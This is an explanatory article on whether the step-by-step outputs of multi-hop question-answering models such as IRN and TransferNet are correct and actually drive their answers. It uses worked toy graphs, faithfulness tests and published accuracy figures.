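# Step-by-Step Outputs as Explanations of Multi-Hop Neural Reasoning: Are the Steps Correct, and Does the Model Use Them?

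## What per-step outputs are and two ways to judge them

Multi-hop inference means answering a question by chaining two or more facts, using each one to help find the next. Finding out where someone's mother works, for example, requires identifying the mother and then looking up her employer. Many neural networks that answer such questions produce readable intermediate results, such as a probability for each relation they might follow next, a score for every entity reached so far or, in present-day language models, a written sentence. A per-step output is any such result that a model shows, or that an observer can read from it, before its final answer.

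Developers often present these outputs as an explanation of the answer. In *TransferNet*, Shi, Cao and colleagues (2021) call their question-answering model "highly-transparent" because a reader can follow which words, relations and entities it activates at each step. An explanation like this can fail because a displayed step is false, or because the step is true but played no part in producing the answer. A check for one fault can easily miss the other, and either can occur even when the final answer is correct.

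The clearest examples come from question answering over a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity. Freebase and Wikidata are large public knowledge graphs. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a question about the first wife of a TV producer nominated for *The Jeff Probst Show*. A system has to follow the relation "nominee" from the show to Jeff Probst and then "spouse" from Probst to his wife. Each move along a relation is a hop. One hop is often not enough because, as *KG-Reasoner* (2026) points out, large graphs are sparse and incomplete, so there may be no single fact that connects the question to its answer.

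Lan and colleagues note that datasets generally supply only questions and answers, so a system has to work out the intermediate relations with no guidance except the final answer. This is called end-task supervision, and it causes much of the trouble with per-step outputs.

### Two hops with numbers

An example graph has six facts. Ana's mother is Bea, Ana's brother is Carl and Ana's friend is Dan. Bea and Carl work at the same hospital. Dan works at a school. The question is where Ana's mother works.

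The arithmetic of Shi and colleagues suits the example. Their model gives the entity named in the question, here Ana, a score of 1 and every other entity a score of 0. From the question it then computes a relation distribution, the probabilities it gives to the relations it might follow. These come from a softmax, a function that turns arbitrary numbers into positive ones adding up to 1. Suppose the first hop's distribution is:

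| mother | brother | friend | works at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The model moves Ana's score along all four relations at once, in proportion to these probabilities. Bea receives 0.90, Carl 0.05 and Dan 0.04. No entity receives the remaining 0.01, because the graph has no workplace for Ana. The resulting entity scores are a partial aggregation, the combined result after some but not all steps. Bea is the bridge entity because she links the first fact to the second but does not appear in the question.

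For the second hop the model computes a fresh distribution, say 0.90 for "works at" and 0.10 spread over the other three relations. Bea, Carl and Dan have no mothers, brothers or friends in this graph (it omits the fact that Bea is Carl's mother too, and real graphs have gaps just like that one), so only "works at" leads anywhere:

- hospital: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.855
- school: 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036

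The model answers "hospital". In matrix form, let the row vector $a^{t-1}$ hold the entity scores before hop $t$, and let $W^t_{ij}$ be the probability of the relation that leads from entity $i$ to entity $j$, or the sum of the probabilities if there are several such relations. The scores after the hop are then $a^t = a^{t-1}W^t$.

Not every question needs two hops, so Shi and colleagues take a weighted sum of the entity scores from all hops, with weights that the model computes from the question. *End-to-End Entity Resolution and Question Answering Using Differentiable Knowledge Graphs* (2021) uses a similar method. With a weight of 0.1 on one hop and 0.9 on two, the hospital's final score is 0.77 and Bea's is 0.09.

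*Differentiable Reasoning over a Virtual Knowledge Base* (2020) treats the intermediate entities as a hidden sequence, where each entity's probability depends on the one before and the training data includes only the last. The hospital's score of 0.855 can also be read this way, as a sum over two hidden chains, with 0.81 from the chain through Bea and 0.045 from the chain through Carl.

Some models compute a distribution for each word, or token, of the question instead of for each hop. *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) uses a softmax to compare every question word with a vocabulary of concepts, and words that match nothing closely stay as they are. Given Ana's question, such a model would ideally match the word "mother" to the relation "mother" and the word "work" to "works at". These distributions show how the model interprets each word, but a later component must put the relations in order,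 and the distributions don't show whether it does so correctly. The right order can differ from the word order. "Who employs the mother of Ana?" mentions employment before the mother, although the model has to find the mother first.

### Wrong steps and unused steps

Suppose the two first-hop numbers are swapped, so the model gives "brother" 0.90 and "mother" 0.05, and everything else stays the same. Carl then gets 0.90 and Bea gets 0.05. The hospital's score is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90, which is again 0.855.

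The gold step is the intermediate result that annotators or the data's construction mark as correct. Here it is "mother" and then Bea, so the model has reached the right answer through a wrong step. Both answer scores are the same as before, so under end-task supervision the two models incur the same loss on this question, and the loss does not favour the one that goes through Bea. Distinguishing them requires questions about people whose mothers and brothers work in different places.

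Still, the display in this version is honest in one respect. It shows "brother" and Carl, and the model did go through Carl. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper about the written reasoning of language models, allow for this case: a faithful account need not show correct reasoning, because the model can itself reason incorrectly. (They then include correct reasoning among four conditions that they call jointly necessary for faithfulness, which is hard to square with the concession. The concession seems the better view. Anyone debugging the model needs to see Carl.)

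In another version, the model displays the same scores as in the original, 0.90 for "mother" and 0.90 for Bea, but a different part of the network produces the answer. During training, that part learned that questions containing the word "work" usually have the answer "hospital", so it outputs "hospital" whatever the entity scores are. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without the intended steps. The displayed scores are a readout, an output computed from the model's internal state that later steps may or may not use, and in this version no later step uses them.

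*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such shortcuts in language models as a direct path from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. In its terms, which also apply here, steps are sufficient when they contain the information the answer requires, and necessary when the model actually uses them. Bea's 0.90 is sufficient for "hospital" but not necessary in this case, because the model doesn't use it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) makes the same distinction when it says that "what is known" does not imply "what is used".

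Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | Answer depends on the step | Answer does not depend on the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Step correct** | Displays "mother", Bea; reaches the hospital through Bea | Displays "mother", Bea; takes "hospital" from the shortcut |
| **Step incorrect** | Displays "brother", Carl; reaches the hospital through Carl | Displays "friend", Dan; takes "hospital" from the shortcut |

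The answer is "hospital" in every cell. Only the display with Dan gives itself away, since Dan works at a school.

Studies of language models find a comparable spread, although they usually sort by whether the final answer is correct, not by whether each step is. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 pieces of written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Among the correct answers, 605 came with faithful reasoning and 185 (23%) with unfaithful reasoning. Among the wrong answers, the counts were 189 and 204 (52%). A correct answer is therefore some evidence that the reasoning was labelled faithful, but not enough to rely on in a particular case. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which computes unfaithfulness from the model's behaviour without human labels, found no consistent association with correctness across datasets and models. Experts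 may find faults more readily in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which could explain why the two results differ. *RFEval* (2026) also argues on conceptual grounds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

A figure from *GRACE* (2026) bears more directly on steps. Of the reasoning traces with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text the model had to work from, 49.5% still arrived at the right answer. In some of them the model had fallen back on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the correct answer. ("Unfaithful" there means departing from the supplied text, which is closer to being wrong than to being unused.)

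### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Step accuracy is how often per-step outputs match the gold steps. The model that goes through Carl gets the first relation wrong and the second right, so its step accuracy for relations on Ana's question is 50%. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people.

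The argument for separating faithfulness from plausibility comes mostly from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They describe a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and they think that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

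Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. If we asked people which features they would rely on themselves and gave their answers back to them as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

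Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with gold labels, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the comparison rewards it for showing what the model should have done. Even when a model was designed to be interpretable, they treat its "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs to be checked. This applies to every model that prints its relation distributions.

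By this standard, the expert labels of Shen and colleagues measure something closer to plausibility. They defend the labels by arguing that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, and that unfaithful reasoning tends to leave visible traces, such as skipped steps. This may often be true, but the shortcut version of Ana's model leaves no trace in what it displays.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers kept refuting explanation methods by counterexample, and could have done so indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, loses information, and so must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather measure faithfulness by degree. The degree might be judged for particular models and tasks (a method could be faithful enough for film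 reviews but not for question answering) or for regions of the input, down to a single question.

In the original version of Ana's model, the second hop multiplies the exact entity scores that the first hop produces, so an explanation of that part of the computation can be strictly faithful despite this argument. The missing information is from earlier in the computation, because the display shows 0.90 for "mother" but not how the model got that number from the question.

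The argument that a model can use its steps to a greater or lesser degree is convincing for models with more than one route to the answer. Suppose the final score is a mixture, with a share $g$ from the shortcut and $1-g$ from the chain of hops. The answer depends entirely on the displayed steps when $g=0$ and not at all when $g=1$. Actual networks may well lie in between, and for those that do, whether the model uses its steps has no yes-or-no answer.

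### The tests and their limits

Whatever the scale, a test must be able to show that an explanation fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which adopts the graded view, requires this because a check that cannot fail would count almost anything as an explanation. A harder problem is that the model's true reasoning is not available for comparison. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that existing tests are proxies for different aspects of faithfulness. In Sun's experiments on written reasoning, training a model to score better on one measure did not consistently improve its scores on the others.

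The simplest test compares the model's steps with gold steps, which give the correct relation and entity for each hop, and counts the matches. This measures step accuracy but not whether the model uses the steps, since the model with the shortcut gets a perfect score. A mismatch may mean that the model reasons badly or that the explanation misreports what the model does, as Lyu and colleagues observe of implausible explanations in general. Some authors nevertheless call step accuracy faithfulness. For example, *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) calls a component of a network faithful when its outputs are correct.

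An intervention changes an intermediate result to test whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. For example, we can set Dan's score after the first hop to 1 and everybody else's to 0. If the model uses these scores, it should now answer "school", with a score of 0.90. If it relies on the shortcut, it will still answer "hospital". The edit must change the predicted answer, so replacing Bea with Carl would be useless because the hospital employs them both.

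In the mixed model, suppose the shortcut gives "hospital" 0.90. After the switch to Dan, the school scores $0.90(1-g)$ and the hospital $0.90g$, so the answer flips whenever $g$ is below one half. A model that gets 40% of its score from the shortcut therefore passes and one that gets 60% fails, although they differ only modestly in how much they use the shortcut. Recording the change in the scores as well as the change of answer would show how much the model relies on the shortcut.

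Interventions can make a step look more or less important than it is. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain of reasoning may be unlike anything the model would generate itself, so the answer may change because the edit is unusual rather than because the step is important. They also describe redundant pathways, where one route takes over after an experimenter blocks another. This happens in Ana's graph. About 95% of the hospital's original score came through Bea, but when her score is set to 0 in the original model, the hospital still beats the school, 0.045 to 0.036, on Carl's contribution alone. An answer that changes as predicted is therefore good evidence that the step can affect the output on that input, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use the step.

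An explanation that can produce answers by itself can be compared formally with the model. One example is the rule that if X's mother is Y and Y works at Z, then X's mother works at Z. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the usual measure is fidelity, the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. Ana's graph is too easy a test, because a rule through the mother and a rule through the brother both give "hospital", so both have perfect fidelity to all the models so far. A proof that covers every possible graph is far stronger. It can show that the model gives every answer the rules give (soundness), that the rules give every answer the model gives (completeness), or both. Such a proof still covers only the answers. Extending it to the model's inner process requires a further premise, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list that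 premise among the assumptions their field relies on and do not defend it.

In the remaining test, people look at the display and predict when the model will fail. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) applies this test to a network that answers questions about images by running a sequence of small modules, with names such as "find" and "compare". Evaluators saw the intermediate outputs but not the final answer, and judged whether the model had answered correctly. The model had failed on half of the questions, so guessing would score 50%.

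One version of the network was trained on expert-written module sequences and another was not. People rated the expert-trained version slightly clearer (3.47 against 3.33 on a four-point scale) but predicted its failures less accurately (54.5% against 62.5%). Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to display an intuitive sequence that was not how it solved the problem. If so, its steps became more plausible but less faithful. The evidence is weak because each percentage has a margin of about seven points and the two ranges overlap, although only the predictions for the version without expert sequences are clearly above chance.

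Even if an explanation helps users predict whether a model's answer is right, it may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model decides.

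## Interpretable Reasoning Network: checking each hop against a known path

To compare a model's steps with gold steps, researchers need questions whose correct steps they already know. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2018), in *An Interpretable Reasoning Network for Multi-Relation Question Answering*, built a dataset of such questions, PathQuestion, and a model to answer them. They extracted paths of two and three hops from a part of Freebase with 13 relations and more than 60,000 triples, then turned each path into a question with hand-written templates and synonyms. Each question therefore comes with the path that generated it. A harder version, PathQuestion-Large, uses a more complex part of Freebase.

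The Interpretable Reasoning Network (IRN) displays a relation and an entity at each hop. Given the question "What does John Hays Hammond's kid do for a living?", it picks the relation Children, then Profession, then the special relation Terminal, which means stop.

### The arithmetic of a hop

IRN represents words, relations and entities as vectors of 50 numbers and reaches an answer by adding and subtracting them, whereas the model in Ana's example moved scores along the edges of a graph. An auxiliary training task on the graph's triples arranges the vectors so that an entity plus a relation lands near the right neighbour.

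IRN keeps two running vectors. The question vector $q$ represents what remains of the question, and the state vector $s$ starts out as the vector of the entity that the question names. At hop $h$ the model first computes a relation distribution, where $r_j$ is the vector of relation $j$:

$$g^h_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left((M_{rq}r_j)^\top q^{h-1} + (M_{rs}r_j)^\top s^{h-1}\right)$$

The learned matrices $M_{rq}$ and $M_{rs}$ translate relation vectors into the spaces of the question and the state. A relation gets a high probability if it fits both what the question still asks and where the reasoning has got to. The model then averages all the relation vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the average twice:

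$$\hat r^h = \sum_j g^h_j r_j, \qquad q^h = q^{h-1} - M_{rq}\hat r^h, \qquad s^h = s^{h-1} + M_{rs}\hat r^h$$

The subtraction removes the part of the question that the hop has dealt with, so after "kid" the model can process "do for a living". Zhou and colleagues checked the translation by listing the question words closest to each relation. The closest words to Profession were "profession", "do", "working" and "occupation", as one would hope.

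Last, the model scores every entity $e_j$ against the new state and displays the winner:

$$o^h_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(e_j^\top M_{se}s^h\right)$$

The cycle repeats until Terminal comes out on top.

### Which parts of the display matter

The model uses the average relation vector $\hat r^h$ to compute both $q^h$ and $s^h$, and the next hop starts from those two. Later hops don't use the entity scores $o^h$, so replacing the displayed middle entity with a random name would not change the answer. The displayed entity is a readout that still carries information, because training penalised the model for states that gave the wrong middle entity, and the next hop uses the state.

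This matters for the paper's own example of diagnosing a failure, in which IRN failed to answer where the child of Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. died. The middle entity displayed was Rosemary Kennedy, one of his children, whose death is missing from the graph. Under IRN's equations, the second hop doesn't look up any facts about Rosemary. It adds a vector for the place of death to a state that would have been the same whatever name was displayed. The missing record therefore didn't stop the model at Rosemary, as the display might suggest. At most, her name indicates that the state was closer to her than to her siblings.

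The case that the relations are part of the computation is much stronger. The model adds only relation averages to the state, so the wording of the question can influence the answer only through those averages. The shortcut in Ana's model would not be possible here.

The model, though, uses a weighted average of all the relation vectors, and a display of the top relation leaves out the others. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the matrices change nothing. Ana is at (0, 0), her mother Bea at (4, 0), her friend Dan at (0, 4) and her brother Carl at (3, 3). The vector for "mother" is (4, 0) and the one for "friend" is (0, 4). If the model gives "mother" a weight of 0.6 and "friend" 0.4, the state moves from Ana's position to (2.4, 1.6). Taking the dot product of each person's vector with this state gives Bea 9.6, Dan 6.4 and Carl 12. The display then reads "mother, Carl", which has the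 right relation but the wrong person. With the pure "mother" vector, Bea would have beaten Carl by 16 to 12. A display of the full distribution would have shown readers that "friend" also had substantial weight.

A second limitation is that the final state doesn't record the order of the hops, because it is built by addition and $a+b=b+a$. If the model puts all its probability on one relation at each hop, "the wife of Ana's father" and "the father of Ana's wife" lead to the same final state and the same answer scores. The displayed order can therefore be correct without affecting the answer.

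### Step accuracy

Zhou and colleagues took the most probable relation and entity at each hop and compared them with the gold path, counting only exact matches. The last column below comes from a separate evaluation that accepted any valid answer, and is averaged over five runs. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Relation 1 | Entity 1 | Relation 2 | Entity 2 | Relation 3 | Answer (exact) | Answer (any valid) |
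|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathQuestion, 2 hops | 100 | 95.7 | 100 | – | – | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| PathQuestion, 3 hops | 100 | 88.3 | 100 | 77.2 | 100 | 73.8 | 87.7 |
| PathQuestion-Large, 2 hops | 96.8 | 72.2 | 83.6 | – | – | 67.3 | 72.5 |
| PathQuestion-Large, 3 hops | 80.8 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| WorldCup2014, 2 hops | 100 | 53.1 | 100 | – | – | 52.8 | 98.1 |

The perfect relation scores on PathQuestion are less impressive than they look. In *UHop*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran an existing relation-matching network on the same dataset. It chose the correct relation path for 100% of two-hop questions and 99.6% of three-hop ones. They point out that the templates leave obvious patterns to learn and that the relations often repeat. In the two-hop test set, the network chose from about four candidate paths per question.

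PathQuestion also makes stopping easy, because each subset contains questions of only one length. When Chen and colleagues mixed two-hop and three-hop questions, IRN's answer accuracy was 53.6% on PathQuestion and 52.9% on PathQuestion-Large. But they had to use the publicly released code, and its developers told them that it wasn't the version in the paper, which they had never released. Zhou and colleagues report 90.7% on a mixture of one-hop and two-hop WorldCup2014 questions. It is therefore unclear how well the stop signal works, and outsiders can't easily find out. IRN's reported answer accuracy also varies by source, with a public leaderboard, *PathQuestion*, listing 96.0%, 91.9% and 78.3% on the same two-hop questions.

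The entity columns are harder to interpret. On three-hop PathQuestion, every relation is right, yet entity accuracy falls from 88.3% to 77.2% to 73.8% over the three hops. Zhou and colleagues attribute declines like this to errors that accumulate along the path. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) provide independent support in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*. They found that models trained on single facts did poorly on chains, even when every fact in the chain had been in the training data. Such training ranks the right neighbour above the wrong ones but leaves a small error in the predicted position, and these errors add up over several hops. When they added whole paths to one such model's training, its score on these Freebase chains rose from 49.3 to 82.1 out of 100.

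Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy on three-hop PathQuestion rises from 73.8% to 87.7% when any valid answer counts, so some of the entities marked wrong must have been correct.

### When several paths are correct

In the extreme case, WorldCup2014, IRN gets both relations right every time but misses the middle entity on almost half the questions, and it still gives a valid answer 98.1% of the time.

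The dataset comes from Zhang, Winn and Tomioka's *Gaussian Attention Model and Its Application to Knowledge Base Embedding* (2016) and covers the 736 players at the 2014 football World Cup. Some of its two-hop questions ask which country a player's club is in. These have only one path, because a player has one club and a club has one country. Others ask for a club that has a player from a given country, such as Australia. Any Australian in the squad can be the middle entity, but the gold path names only one, and nothing in the question indicates which.

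Zhou and colleagues' two-hop set has 1,472 questions, exactly twice the number of players, which suggests one question of each type per player. Squads had 23 members, so a flawless model would match the gold player on all of the club-location questions and on about one in 23 of the others, or 52.2% overall. IRN's 53.1% is as good as anyone could expect, and the score is low because of a fault in the marking.

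(One figure doesn't fit this account. The memory network discussed below gives a valid answer on 92.8% of these questions. If half of them have only one valid answer, it should match the gold answer on at least 42.8%, but its exact-match score is 38.2%. The two evaluations may have used different runs, or the test set may not divide evenly between the types.)

Guu and colleagues had already used a measure that avoids the problem. At each step they take the full set $V$ of entities that the path validly leads to, compute for each one the fraction of incorrect candidates that it outranks, and average:

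$$\mathrm{RQ} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\mathrm{quantile}(t)$$

A model that ranks all 23 Australians above everyone else scores a perfect 1, whichever Australian it ranks first. We could have used this score to measure how much of IRN's decline over three hops was real error.

A path should not count as correct just because it ends at a correct answer. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a question about a newspaper where several paths lead to plausible answers. One looks up the newspaper's language directly. Only the annotated path respects the question's condition about the region, going first to the region where the newspaper circulates and then to the languages spoken there. *The Path Matters* (2026), which tests small language models on graph navigation, counts any valid answer as a success but scores the path separately.

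A sensible compromise is to require the gold relations and accept every entity they lead to, but this can still let in wrong entities. In PathQuestion, "daughter" and "son" are both synonyms for the relation Children, so a son would be accepted for a question about somebody's daughter. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) encountered the general problem when it restored the larger graphs from which the PathQuestion datasets came. The annotated relations then led to more endpoints, with no guarantee that each was a correct answer, so the study kept the released answers and paths as its main targets.

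Graph size matters here because smaller graphs have fewer rival paths. According to *Theseus in the Graph* (2026), the public release of PathQuestion includes filtered graphs of only 1,211 triples for the two-hop questions and 2,839 for the three-hop questions. Exact matching against one gold path would probably look even harsher on a fuller graph.

### The memory network without a middle entity

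For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on a key-value memory network, an architecture from Miller, Fisch and colleagues' *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016). The network stores each fact as a key, which holds the subject and relation (such as "Blade Runner, directed by"), and a value, which holds the object ("Ridley Scott"). At each hop it compares its query $q$ with all the keys, turns the matches into probabilities $p_i$ and uses these as weights to compute a sum $o$ of the values. It then forms a new query, $R(q+o)$, with a different learned matrix $R$ for each hop. After the last hop it compares the query with the possible answers.

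On two-hop PathQuestion, this network matched the gold answer 91.6% of the time, close to IRN's 93.4%, but matched the middle entity only 1.6% of the time. On three hops, its answer accuracy was slightly higher than IRN's, at 77.4% against 73.8%, but its accuracy on the two middle entities was 0.3% and 0.1%. The two models would seem about equally good at multi-hop inference if judged only by their answers.

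Zhou and colleagues conclude that all the network's hops are directed at the final answer and none at the entities along the way. This is plausible because training rewards only the final answer, but the 1.6% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. To get a middle entity, they applied the network's answer distribution to its earlier hops, where training had given that distribution no meaning. The network might represent the child in a form that this readout can't detect.

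They also enter "not applicable" for the network's relations. But every key contains a relation, so the most probable key at each hop would have supplied a relation, and its value an entity. The key probabilities do feed the next hop, which makes them a better candidate for an explanation than the readout the authors scored.

Some evidence suggests that the network didn't need the middle entity. Zhou and colleagues had used the answer path to select the facts in its memory, so much of the search was already done. When they deleted half of the graph's triples, the network still gave a valid answer to 90.2% of two-hop questions, compared with 93.7% with the full graph. If the deletions were random, both facts of a two-hop path would survive only about a quarter of the time. IRN held up similarly well, at 93.7%. Both models must have learned a good deal from the training questions themselves,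 perhaps because the templates produce many differently worded questions about the same people. A path that IRN displays can therefore look like a chain of stored facts even when some of those facts have been deleted from the graph.

### Substituting the true relations

Zhou and colleagues also intervened on IRN's steps by replacing the model's average relation vector at each hop with the gold relation's vector, in both the question update and the state update. They then evaluated the answers again.

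| Dataset | Original | True relations | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathQuestion, 2 hops | 96.0% | 98.0% | 2.0 |
| PathQuestion, 3 hops | 87.7% | 90.0% | 2.3 |
| PathQuestion-Large, 2 hops | 72.5% | 75.5% | 3.0 |
| PathQuestion-Large, 3 hops | 71.0% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

They take the gains to show that a user can improve the answer by correcting intermediate predictions. On PathQuestion, however, the top relation was already right on every question, so a user looking at IRN's top relations would have seen no mistake to correct. The substitution can only have helped by removing the other relations from the average, just as the pure "mother" vector restored Bea in the example above. The effect is small, since two points on a test set of about 190 questions is four questions, but it is the paper's best evidence that the hidden part of the mixture can change answers.

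On PathQuestion-Large, by contrast, correcting the relations helped surprisingly little. The model picked the wrong second relation on 16.4% of two-hop questions, but correcting all the relations reduced failures only from 27.5% to 24.5%. Most of the model's mistakes therefore have another cause, presumably vectors that don't land on the right entity. Zhang and colleagues had found the same thing in their own model two years earlier. For questions asking for a club with a player from a given country, only 19.6% of the correct answers outranked every incorrect one, and supplying the true relations raised this to just 20.2%.

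Another weakness of the experiment as a test of faithfulness is that it only pushes the model towards the right answer. An answer that was already correct usually stays correct, and at 96% accuracy there are few other cases. Substituting a wrong relation would be much more informative. For instance, if Place of Birth replaced Profession, the model should respond with the birthplace of Hammond's child. The equations guarantee that the state would change, but an experiment is needed to show whether it would change to the right birthplace.

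### Steps the model was taught

All the step scores come from a model trained on gold paths. Its loss function has a term for the relation and a term for the entity at every hop, weighted equally. A score of 100% on relations therefore shows that IRN learned to name the relations it was taught, but does not show whether a network would find those steps without being shown them.

Zhou and colleagues trained a version on final answers only, dropping the losses for the intermediate hops. On PathQuestion, this version gave a valid answer to 91.9% of two-hop questions and 83.3% of three-hop questions, compared with 96.0% and 87.7% for the main model. The gap grew to more than nine points on PathQuestion-Large, where it scored 63.0% on two hops and 61.8% on three, compared with 72.5% and 71.0% for the main model.

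The answer-only version still beat two older systems that were also trained only on answers. Those systems match a question to an answer without any hops, and they reached 78.7% and 74.4% on two-hop PathQuestion. The authors infer that multi-hop reasoning helps even without gold paths. They may be right, but they scored the steps only for the model trained on gold paths. The answer-only version uses the same equations and would also output a relation and an entity at every hop, but its 91.9% answer accuracy is compatible with those steps being nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

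## TransferNet: relation and entity scores at every hop

TransferNet, the 2021 model of Shi and colleagues, learns almost entirely from final answers, like the version of Zhou and colleagues' network trained without gold paths. It displays words, relations and entities at every hop. Its reported accuracy is 100% on the two-hop and three-hop questions in MetaQA, a dataset of more than 400,000 questions about films.

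Ana's example already used the model's rule for moving scores along a graph. The model's other parts produce the relation distributions and turn the entity scores into an answer.

### From question words to an answer

TransferNet first encodes the question with a recurrent network that reads it in both directions. This gives one vector $q$ for the whole question and a vector $h_i$ for each word. At hop $t$ the model computes

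$$b^t_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(f^t(q)\cdot h_i\right), \qquad q^t = \sum_i b^t_i h_i, \qquad p^t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{MLP}(q^t)\right)$$

Each hop has its own function $f^t$, which turns the question vector into a key, and the attention weight $b^t_i$ measures how well word $i$ matches that key. The vector $q^t$ is the average of the word vectors, weighted by attention, and a small trained network (the MLP) converts it into the relation distribution $p^t$. These probabilities fill the matrix $W^t$, and the entity scores move along the graph by $a^t = a^{t-1}W^t$, as in Ana's example.

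TransferNet chooses the relations for all its hops from the question alone, because the formula for $p^t$ doesn't include entity scores. The entities it reaches at the first hop therefore cannot change the relation it follows at the second.

The multiplication adds up scores from several paths, so an entity's score can reflect the number of paths that reach it and can exceed 1. Because scores above 1 can destabilise training, TransferNet divides each of them by itself after every hop, which reduces it to 1. Training treats the divisor as a constant, so it can still adjust the parameters that produced the score. Without this truncation, average accuracy on MetaQA falls from 99.4% to 94.7%.

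The answer is the entity with the highest score in $a^* = \sum_t c_t a^t$, where $c_t$ is the weight of hop $t$. Training reduces the distance between $a^*$ and a target that has 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every other entity. On MetaQA, Shi and colleagues also gave the model the correct number of hops as a small extra training signal, so the supervision did not come entirely from the end task. Without this signal, performance drops by only 0.8 points.

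### An example with a misleading display

Suppose the question is who starred in the films that Mara directed. Mara directed one film, *Harbour*, with the actress Ines. She also wrote eight other films, all with the actor Olaf. Take a two-hop version of the model with these relation distributions:

| | directed | wrote | starred | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Hop 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

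After the first hop, *Harbour* has a score of 0.85 and each of the eight other films has 0.15. If the "other" relations lead nowhere from these films, the second hop gives:

- Ines: 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765
- Olaf: 8 × 0.15 × 0.90 = 1.08, which truncation reduces to 1

With hop weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the final scores are 0.95 for Olaf, 0.73 for Ines and 0.04 for *Harbour*. The model outputs "Olaf", which is wrong.

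Shi and colleagues' figure highlights entities and relations that score above 0.8. Here, this would show Mara, "directed", *Harbour*, "starred" and Olaf. Both relations and the bridge entity are correct, but the eight films that produced the answer are missing. A careful reader could still notice that Olaf isn't in *Harbour*. If he were in it too, the display would show a complete and correct path to him, although 1.08 of his raw score of 1.845 would have come through films below the threshold.

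Training discourages distributions like these. If an answer has only one path to it, its final score is the product of the relation probabilities and the hop weight. None of these exceeds 1, so for the product to reach 0.95, each must be at least 0.95. Training therefore pushes TransferNet toward sharp relation distributions wherever some answers depend on a single path. This is more reassuring for MetaQA, where the model fits the data almost perfectly, than for WebQSP, where its accuracy is 71.4%. WebQSP is a smaller set of real search questions over Freebase, with 572 relations to choose from.

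### What the answer must pass through

In the knowledge-graph version, the wording of the question can affect the answer only through the relation distributions and the hop weights, which rules out the shortcut in Ana's example. A full list of these numbers and the entity scores would be faithful to the rest of the computation, but only part of that list is highlighted.

Readers also need the hop weights to interpret the display. The MetaQA version always computes three hops, even for a two-hop question. Relations and entities at the third hop can then have high scores but contribute almost nothing to the answer, because the third hop's weight, $c_3$, is close to 0. The display also marks question words in red if their attention is above 0.05, so a word with 6% of the attention looks the same as a word with 90%.

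Shi and colleagues also built a version in which sentences replace the relation labels. An edge might be the sentence "was published in", with placeholders for the two entities. Each sentence gets its own score between 0 and 1, so many can score high at once. To save computation, the model follows only edges that start from entities with a score above 0.7, and keeps at most 400 of these edges. Lower-scoring entities therefore can't contribute to the next hop without being highlighted, as they can in the label version, so the highlighted entities are a better guide to the hops.

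The text version has a different gap, however. "Was published in" connects *Harry Potter* both to the United Kingdom and to 1997, so the hops cannot distinguish a question about where from one about when. Shi and colleagues therefore added a language mask. From the question vector alone, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for every entity in the graph, and multiplies the final scores by these numbers:

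$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{MLP}(q)), \qquad \hat a^* = m \odot a^*$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entity's score is multiplied by its own mask value. Entities that the hops didn't reach have a score of zero, so the mask can't make them the answer. But it can select any entity the hops did reach, without using the graph. Removing the mask lowers average accuracy on text from 95.8% to 62.1%.

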